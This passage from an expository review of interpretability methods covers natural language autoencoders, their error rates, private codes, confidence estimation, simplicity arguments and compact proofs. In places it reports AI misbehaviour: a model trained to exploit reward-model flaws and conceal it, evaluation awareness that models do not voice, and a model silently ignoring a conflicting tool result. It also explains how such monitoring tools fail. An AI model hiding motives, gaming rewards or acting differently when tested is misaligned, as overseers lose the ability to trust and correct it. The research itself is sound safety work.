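where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left average to zero, as do all four directions together. "It points right or up" also rules out half of the possibilities, but its average has a length of 0.71, which reduces the error to 0.59. Two equally informative true statements can therefore earn very different rewards. The example doesn't reveal how often this happens with real activations, which have thousands of dimensions.

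### How many of the claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract and check the claims about the input text in each explanation. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, one explanation included the name of a specific chronicle that did not appear in the text. Like this one, most false claims were at least related to the text.

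Lek and colleagues got worse results from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each explanation into claims and had a language model judge whether the text up to that point supported them. It judged that the text contradicted or did not support 92.6% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. One source text gave the real name of a performer, Jonn Hart. The explanation correctly indicated that the passage was about someone's real name, but then gave three wrong names.

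Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs on three models and tracked them during training. As reconstruction improved, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. This doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's flat rate, because the models and judges differed and Anthropic tracked writing quality separately. Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which NLAs with different starting summaries reached similar reconstruction accuracy, even though their explanations differed in plausibility.

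The explanations were still informative, since a judge that saw only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. A claim can also be unsupported without being false. At the line break in the couplet, the text so far doesn't support "the next line will end with rabbit", but the claim may correctly describe what the model has prepared. The high shares of unsupported claims are therefore strong evidence against trusting details about the input, but weaker evidence against trusting claims that go beyond it.

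The figure for Qwen2.5-7B also affects how to interpret Denamganaï's result, because Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. If most of the verbalizer's claims were false, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the original to win.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, asked which claims the reconstruction depends on. For each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, Dingeto changed that claim alone to a false alternative and measured the drop in the reconstruction score:

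drop(c) = score(z) − score(z with claim c changed)

The full explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because a control test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the score stayed high after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the general subject. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. A verbalizer that learned its style from detailed summaries may be adding details that the activation lacks.

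### Private codes

A false claim can also help the reconstructor rebuild an activation. Suppose that an NLA for the email classifier writes "the sender is a dentist" whenever the sender's address is forged. If the reconstructor learns to link that sentence with forged addresses, the two models share a private code, and the reconstructor can rebuild the activation perfectly even though the sentence is false.

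Dingeto looked for such codes in stories and marketplace listings built from templates, where the truth of every statement was known. The codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the coded parts of the text, the share of statements that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the verbalizer's outputs. The share of coded statements that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements continued to matter. An independent reconstructor is therefore a good test for codes, but it won't catch a false detail that both reconstructors ignore.

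Released NLAs show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly. When Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite explanations, the median rewrite harmed reconstruction 2.1% as much as substituting an explanation of a different activation. However, when Dingeto trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model, its reconstruction depended on 48% of the words it claimed were in the text, and only 6% of those words were really there. Private codes may therefore appear outside artificial data, at least in small models.

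### Why claims about beliefs are harder to check

Denamganaï separates facts that the conversation settles from facts about the model's processing, such as what it plans. Anyone can check a summary's claim that "the text mentions a forged address" by reading the text, but reading it can't confirm that "the model suspects a test." An activation might in principle settle some facts about processing, but researchers would need to know the model's internal state already to tell whether an NLA had reported them correctly.

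Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses, reading them for themes, and confirming them by other methods. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, is less cautious and presents the method as one that "does speak for itself". Šekrst and Geld consider the advice sound but object that it is hardest to follow where the NLA is most valuable. Researchers can usually confirm a hypothesis about ordinary behavior, they say, but have no independent record of hidden goals and deception to check an explanation against.

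Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the probability that an uncheckable one is wrong. This is a reasonable precaution, but the bound may not hold. An activation might represent the model's plan more or less clearly than a name from three paragraphs earlier. If it represents the plan more clearly, claims about the plan would be more accurate than claims about the name, and the bound would fail.

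### Cases where the explanations were useful

While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer.

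Attribution graphs supported this hypothesis about where 491 came from. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the earlier answer influenced the output more strongly than the tool's result did. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graphs don't test this reading of the references to deception.

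Early versions of Opus 4.6 also sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When one switched to Russian, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian long before the switch. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. These examples strongly support the explanations because the training data are independent of the NLA.

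In another test, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, so an NLA could not recover the word just by copying nearby text. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations contained the secret word at 14–27% of positions in 12 such models, even though the NLAs had been trained only on the original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

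Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Summaries from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system, but those from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits that resulted from the motive.

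### Tests of evaluation awareness

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and it may not write its suspicion down. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6. They counted the response as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. They couldn't observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief:

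- **Real use and evaluations.** The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
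- **Realism.** When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The method did badly on one evaluation that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected this suspicion. The 50 tokens often fell outside the relevant passage, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations of tokens next to it. A lack of references to testing in the explanations is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

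Šekrst and Geld accept that these tests reveal some internal state that differs between evaluations and real use, but they argue that this state need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same test results.

The steering result partly addresses them, since steering leaves the prompt's format unchanged. But the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing a prompt that stated the model was being tested with one that did not. Steering could therefore make the verbalizer write about tests just by adding that topic to the activation, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. The evidence supports using the rate to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but not treating 20% as the model's degree of belief.

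### Checking claims one at a time

The easiest remedy is to check whether a claim recurs in the explanations of nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final explanation were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier positions. However, neighboring activations can be similar, so mistakes may recur too.

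They also deleted claims individually. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Dingeto changed claims instead of deleting them, which doesn't settle this either. Changing a true claim may leave the score the same, and if the score does change, that may be because the claim is part of a code. Dingeto also tried training the verbalizer to write claims that affect the reconstruction. The training score improved because the verbalizer merged and repackaged its sentences, but an independent check showed no gain.

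To test a claim about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the claim, reconstructing activations from the original and edited versions, and steering the model with the difference, as Anthropic did with the rabbit and the mouse. In another Anthropic test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction. This is good evidence that the state affects the choice, though Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could represent the instructions instead of a belief about them.

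### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which rewards some of the information that ordinary reconstruction misses. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy version of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the noise moves an activation that points right to a spot midway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. The explanation "It is horizontal" rules out up, which improves the estimate, so Flow-NLA rewards it. Averaged over many noise levels, the reward is about one bit, which is the correct value for an explanation that halves the possibilities.

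The table gives the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had fewer writing defects and were about as informative as the retrained NLA's on most tests. But most of the explanations' claims were still unsupported, because the new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

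The LessWrong post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* takes a more direct approach by adding a fact-checking term to the reward. It reports fewer false names with little loss of information. The experiment covered one model, and the check accepts only exact matches with the text. Such a check could also penalize a correct reference to something the model represents internally but has not written, such as a secret word.

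### Training the model to keep content readable

Dingeto argues for changing the model under study instead of the NLA. In this method, called RECAP, small linear classifiers read the activations during the model's training and try to predict chosen facts, such as which words appeared recently. The model then minimizes

total loss = text prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. To reduce its loss, the model has to keep those facts easy to read from its activations.

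On the artificial data, new NLAs trained on models with RECAP described the chosen facts with nearly 100% accuracy, and no private codes appeared. On Pythia-160M, the share of stated words that were in the text rose from 6% to about 45%. A new probe, separate from the classifiers used in training, did better than the NLA. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on a model without RECAP. Dingeto also edited explanations to insert false words while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still had an AUC of 0.95 on these explanations, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

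With 64 chosen words, the model's text prediction was not measurably worse, but with 512 it clearly was. RECAP doesn't help with words that nobody chose, so it can't reveal an unexpected goal. It also doesn't show that the model uses the facts, since changing the relevant activations barely affected the model's behavior. When training continued without the classifiers, the facts became harder to read within a few hundred steps.

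Probes have a related problem, called drift. In Dingeto's experiments, the accuracy of probes that worked on one version of a model fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, but it was represented differently. A linear map between old and new activations for the same texts made the probes work again in all nine cases, without new labels. Anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training therefore has to recalibrate them regularly.

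### Estimating confidence

An explanation is easier to use if it comes with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways to get such an estimate from four activation oracles. The oracles had to name a fine-tuned model's secret word, one of 20 possible words, from activations alone.

Asking an oracle for a confidence score from 0 to 100 was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared worked much better, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.89 at the standard sampling temperature. In one pair of answers, the oracle gave both a score of 100, while repeated sampling gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

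Scoring each of the 20 candidate words directly worked best. Accuracy rose from 22–43% with free-form answers to 53–65%, and the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.96. Most wrong free-form answers were generic words like "secret" or "password", even when the oracle assigned more probability to the right word than to the other candidates.

Direct scoring requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown goal won't have. Repeated sampling doesn't need a list, but the samples can agree on a wrong answer if the oracle makes the same error consistently. These results come from oracles that answer with one word. An NLA's explanation contains many claims, so a similar method would need a separate estimate for each.

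## Whether the simplest adequate account is likely to be true

When several accounts of a model pass the same tests, people tend to choose the simplest. Simple accounts are easier to remember, use and check, even when they are false. Elliott Sober writes in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)* (1998) that the appeal of simple theories is obvious, but that how simplicity can be a guide to truth is a puzzle.

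### Three meanings of "simple"

An account may be simple because it has few parts, because its description is short, or because people find it easy to grasp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls a theory parsimonious if it assumes few kinds of things, and elegant if its basic principles are few and concise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also consider the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. They warn that these measures can rank the same explanations differently.

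Suppose the email classifier is a neural network and an analyst has two accounts of it. In one, the output depends on a single direction in the activations. In the other, the network outputs yes for any message that contains one of ten listed phrases. The second account has more parts but is much shorter, because ten phrases of 25 characters take about 2,000 bits to write down, while a direction in a 4,000-dimensional space takes 4,000 numbers, or 64,000 bits at 16 bits each. Ease of understanding differs from both the number of parts and the length. For the network that learned modular addition, the false account that it adds and carries is easier to understand than one based on waves.

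The number of parts also depends on what the analyst counts. A direction counts as one part if the analyst lists directions, but as thousands if the analyst lists neurons. Norton gives a similar example from physics in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Treating a gas as a continuous fluid seems simpler than treating it as about 10²⁴ molecules if the fluid counts as one part, but the fluid has infinitely many parts if we count everything it can be divided into.

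How long a description is depends on the language it is written in. Norton recalls that in 1920 the astronomer George Ellery Hale found the complications of relativity "altogether too much for my comprehension". By 1973, the standard textbook on general relativity described it as the theory with the simplest geometric foundation, and Newton's theory as the complicated one. Physicists had adopted a mathematical language that suited relativity, though the physics itself had not changed.

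The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This makes the choice of language unimportant for very long descriptions. But a translator can easily be thousands of bits long, which is far more than the difference in length between two one-sentence accounts of a model.

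### Counting the exceptions

A rule can always be made shorter by letting it fail more often. A two-part code prevents this by adding the cost of the failures:

total length = length of the rule + length of the list of exceptions

Imagine sending the classifier's outputs to someone who already has the messages. You can send a rule and then say where it is wrong. If a fraction p of n messages are exceptions, an efficient list of them takes about n × H(p) bits, where

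H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The rule "yes when A is present" is wrong on 2% of the messages in the first sample, and H(0.02) is 0.141. The rule "yes when A or B is present" has no exceptions, but suppose it takes 50 more bits to state.

| Messages | Cost of listing the exceptions to the one-cue rule | Cost of stating the second cue | Shorter account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 bits | 50 bits | One cue |
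| 1,000 | 141 bits | 50 bits | Two cues |

The two accounts are equally long at about 354 messages. In the new setting, where 30% of messages are exceptions, the two-cue account is shorter after only 57. The classifier is the same in every case, so the shortest account can't always be the true one. With 100 messages in the original setting, the one-cue account is shorter because listing two exceptions takes less space than adding a second cue, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that B has no effect.

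The result also depends on the 50-bit figure. In a language with a short word for forged sender addresses, the second cue might take only 10 bits to describe, and the two-cue rule would be preferred even on 100 messages.

People who describe a network's internals often don't count all the information their description requires. "Latent 5,231 detects forged addresses" picks out one latent from a dictionary of 16,384, which takes only 14 bits. But a reader who doesn't already have the dictionary needs that too, and if each activation has 2,304 numbers, the directions of its latents take about 38 million numbers to write down.

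### Simplicity as evidence in its own right

The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth and that this principle needs no support from experience. According to a review by Apologetics 315 (2013), part of his argument is that theories of everything cover all background knowledge, leaving none to judge them by, so only simplicity can decide between those that fit the evidence equally well. People do rely on background knowledge when they compare narrower theories, but Swinburne argues that this presupposes simplicity too. For instance, we reject the idea that one substance contains kinds of atoms found nowhere else because it would make the general laws of chemistry much less simple.

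*Simplicity and natural theology* argues that whatever is right about Swinburne's simplicity criterion follows from a more fundamental criterion, coherence.

Even if Swinburne is right, that gives little reason to think the simplest adequate account of a particular network is true. Researchers are not choosing a theory of everything, and they know a lot about how networks are built and trained. The argument about background knowledge supports simple general laws, such as the expectation that similar training will produce similar networks. But simple laws can have complicated results. For example, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training fits on one line, yet after billions of adjustments the network may have no short description.

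### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

Bayesian reasoning, which compares hypotheses by their likelihood ratio, provides a more limited argument. A hypothesis flexible enough to fit many outcomes can't give each of them a high probability.

Suppose an analyst tests the classifier on three cues, each present or absent, using one message for each of the eight combinations. A rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The first hypothesis is that the classifier outputs yes exactly when cue A is present, which predicts all eight outputs. The second is that it follows some rule based on the three cues, with all 256 equally likely, which gives any particular set of outputs a probability of 1/256. If the outputs match the first hypothesis, the test favors it over the second by 256 to 1.

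This is a good argument for preferring less flexible accounts, but not for preferring shorter ones. "Yes when A is present, or when B is present without C" is longer than the one-cue rule, but it also predicts all eight outputs. If the outputs match its predictions, it gains the same advantage of 256 to 1. If a sample contains no message with B alone, the two rules predict the same outputs, so the evidence doesn't favor either. An analyst who still prefers the shorter rule has assigned it a higher probability from the start, and still needs to justify doing so.

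The penalty is useful in interpretability because researchers often search before they explain. If a training algorithm chose a direction from a space of thousands of dimensions, the claim that this direction controls a behavior is less specific than it looks. The hypothesis tested was "some direction controls this behavior", which is very flexible. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction even in an MLP with random weights.

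### Simplicity as a good strategy

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. The argument concerns someone who picks a rule from a set of candidates because it fits a sample of m cases. In a large and varied set, some bad rule will probably fit the sample by luck. Learning theory measures this danger by the set's capacity d (its VC dimension), the largest number of cases that the rules in the set can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

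true error ≤ error on the sample + c√((d + log(1/δ))/m)

where c is a constant and the true error is the chance of a mistake on a new case from the same source. A set with low capacity therefore gives a better guarantee.

Capacity isn't the same as the number of adjustable parameters. The curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their capacity is infinite because, with suitable values of a, they can separate arbitrarily many points in every possible way.

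When a low-capacity set is too restrictive, the remedy is to divide a richer set into levels of increasing capacity and choose the rule with the lowest sum of sample error and a penalty that rises with the level. Sterkenburg argues for this from two premises, that people who use a rich set have to trade some fit for simplicity in this way to get guarantees of this kind, and that they should want such guarantees. Sterkenburg concedes that no theorem fully establishes the first premise, although one does show that choosing the rule with the best fit won't work.

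It makes sense to favor the simpler levels even without knowing whether the truth is simple, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. In an example with 100 levels, the margin of error is nearly half smaller than it would be without the levels if the best rule is at level 25, and about 2% wider if the best rule is only at level 100.

This argument applies directly to an analyst who wants to predict a model's outputs. If the analyst chose "yes when A is present" from a small set of rules, the rule's 98% agreement should roughly hold for new messages from the same source. It may not hold elsewhere, as happened in the new setting. The guarantee covers only predictions, so it would also apply to the false rule based on the stray formatting mark. Because capacity is a property of the whole set of candidate rules, the guarantee is as strong for a complicated rule chosen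 before seeing the data as for a short one.

### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

Norton denies that the simpler of two adequate hypotheses is, as a general rule, more likely to be true. He argues that when it is reasonable to infer the simpler one, facts about the subject justify the inference.

Norton's example is bird tracks on a beach. People attribute a single line of tracks to one bird, which seems simpler than two one-legged birds hopping in perfect coordination. They attribute hundreds of crisscrossing tracks to a flock, even though one very busy bird would be the simplest explanation by number of birds. In both cases they rely on knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. Norton quotes Sober, who has long held the same view and calls an appeal to simplicity "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory".

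Norton also shows that an account can be adequate, simple and false. A chemist can explain carbon's reactions by assuming there is only one kind of carbon, but carbon has several isotopes, which react in the same way. The difference between them matters to someone who dates old bones by their carbon-14. The one-cue rule is likewise simple and adequate for the first sample, but false.

Sterkenburg replies that a strategy can be good without being a claim about the world. Norton agrees in part, accepting that researchers should often test simple hypotheses first because they are easier to refute. Sterkenburg accepts that preferring simplicity can be a good strategy without simplicity being a sign of truth. So neither gives an analyst grounds to believe an account of a network's internals just because it is the simplest one that passes the tests.

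Norton's view suggests looking for facts about a given network that would make a simple account of it likely. There is good evidence that language models represent the months as a circle because of the statistics of the text, not because circles are simple. Known facts such as backup pathways and feature absorption give less support to the claim that a single feature causes a behavior.

The philosopher Peter Lipton drew a related distinction between the likeliest explanation, the one best supported by the evidence, and the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Lipton thought loveliness is often a guide to likeliness, but this has to be shown for each kind of explanation. In interpretability, people find lovely explanations too easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found them even for random directions in BERT.

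### Thousands of perfect accounts of one small network

If only a few accounts fit a network, a weak preference for simplicity might be enough to choose between them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the accounts that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

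They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its outputs on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the unit's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. For each step of an algorithm, they swapped in activations from other inputs to find units that behaved like that step. They tried only two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

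The median number of accounts (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five. No network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that simplicity can't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that it should be used to do so, since it would be odd to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

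These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by one unnecessary connection, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so reproducing its outputs is an easy test. The circuits only have to be sufficient, whereas a stricter test would also measure how the full network behaves when the circuit is removed, as comprehensiveness does for highlighted words. Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring a causal reason for each part that an account leaves out. They acknowledge that large language models may not have the same problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so has to explain why it would disappear.

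### Virtues other than simplicity

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose judging explanations by a longer list of explanatory virtues, drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Besides simplicity, they stress two others for choosing between rival explanations. A fruitful explanation gives a high probability to data that its author had not seen. A hard-to-vary explanation is one that no small edit would improve, as measured by

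log(probability it gives to the data) − complexity

If the logarithm has base 2 and complexity is measured in bits, this is the length of the two-part code with its sign reversed. With 100 messages, adding "or B" to the one-cue rule improves the fit by 14 bits but adds 50 bits of complexity, so the original rule still scores higher. With 1,000 messages, the same edit improves the fit by 141 bits, so the edited rule scores higher.

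Fruitfulness separates the two rules much more clearly. Suppose the one-cue account includes an exception rate of 2%. In the new setting, where 300 of 1,000 messages are exceptions, encoding the outputs takes about 1,700 bits with the one-cue account and none with the two-cue rule.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework helps researchers say exactly why they prefer an explanation. But they define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so calling simplicity a virtue assumes that it indicates truth without showing that it does. They say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity. Of the four interpretability methods they assess, they consider compact proofs especially promising because these take many of the virtues into account.

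### Compact proofs

A compact proof uses an account of a network to prove that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. Running the network on every input would give the exact share, but this takes too long for all but the smallest networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used accounts of a network's internals to find shorter proofs.

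A typical proof has four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealized version of the network that is easier to analyze.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized version.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, the proof counts the input as a failure, although the network may well get it right. The proof assumes the worst about whatever the account leaves unexplained, so a false account makes the guaranteed accuracy low but can't make the guarantee false.

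Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The table shows the average results of three proofs:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
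| Also use how attention depends on the size of the numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. The guarantee also depended on how faithful the account was. Some proofs treated the head's attention scores as varying along a single direction. Among such proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks where this was more nearly true.

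The main difficulty is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. They expect this to be a serious problem in larger networks.

### A proof that separates rival accounts

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to compare two published accounts of the same kind of network. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues argued that it represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that its neurons instead respond to sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object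 to third place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both accounts were right about individual neurons, but neither explained how the neurons work together. The researchers couldn't derive a useful guarantee of a network's accuracy from either. They then developed a more detailed account that combines the two and tested it on 100 networks. With it, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. For most of the rest, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. They inspected these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit the new account.

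Causal tests had not revealed the weakness of the earlier accounts. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where the account could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it.

In this case the most detailed account gave the best proof. A good account has to reduce the work that remains after someone accepts it, and a very short one may barely reduce it. Similarly, in a two-part code, a short rule with many exceptions has a long total length.

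A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an account, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. As Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out, the account may be correct but incomplete, or the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. A high guarantee also doesn't rule out a different account that supports an equally good proof. Compact proofs can't help with the XOR network, because no proof could be quicker than checking its four inputs.

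### How short an account of a large model can be

A specific account of a large model is nearly always less likely to be true than the possibility that the model does something else, since that possibility covers every other mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. But if we know only that a classifier does something other than check for A, we can't predict its output for any message. So it can be reasonable to develop a specific account while believing that it is probably wrong. It is better still to develop several accounts that rest on different assumptions, because a prediction they all make deserves more confidence than any one of the accounts.

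Researchers disagree about how pessimistic to be. Some point out that neural networks, like living cells, have repeatedly turned out to contain simpler structure than people expected, though often not the structure they had guessed. The network that learned modular addition is one example. Others reply that researchers have explained only small parts of large models, and that these successes are weak evidence about the rest.

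*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), among the most pessimistic sources on this question, argues that a model with terabytes of weights is unlikely to be captured in a paragraph, which is about a kilobyte of text. If it could be, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked as well. Much of a model's size goes to handling unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short account leaves these cases out first, and many of the risks lie in them.

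This is a strong argument against short accounts of everything a model does, but a weaker one against an account of one behavior on a stated range of inputs, which has much less to cover. The article recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, just as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. Descriptions of those patterns are also compressed and can leave out unusual cases in the same way.

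The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, doesn't require explanations to be short. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding an explanation that people can understand as a much more demanding goal than finding any explanation at all. For a fact about GPT-3 as simple as the correlation between "happy" and "smile", it considers explanations with up to 175 billion parameters, as many as the model has.

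An adequate explanation may be longer than the rules of the system it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take about 200 bits to state. Explaining why two patterns tend to appear together might require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules. ARC hopes that computers could still find such explanations with no more computation than it takes to train and run the model. Other programs would then use the explanations to check whether a new output has the same cause as the outputs already explained, so nobody would have to read them.

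## Testing an account by what it predicts

Researchers can test an account of any length through counterfactual prediction, which means using the account to predict what a model will do after they change a specific part of the input or network. For example, the account "the classifier outputs yes only when a message contains a suspicious link" implies that removing the link will turn a yes into a no. If the output stays yes, the account is wrong about that message, even if it fit the original sample well.

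Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes about pork belly too, but it answered no. Chen and colleagues measured

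precision = correct predictions / related questions for which the explanation implies an answer

On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the model had to explain an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so precision does detect bad explanations. But it did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

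A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well someone could predict the answers with no explanation at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured both:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In one study, 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, with and without the explanation. The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.25. The gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations did carry information about how the models would answer.

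However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one question, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. They took only one answer per question, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

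### Why fitting the original cases is not enough

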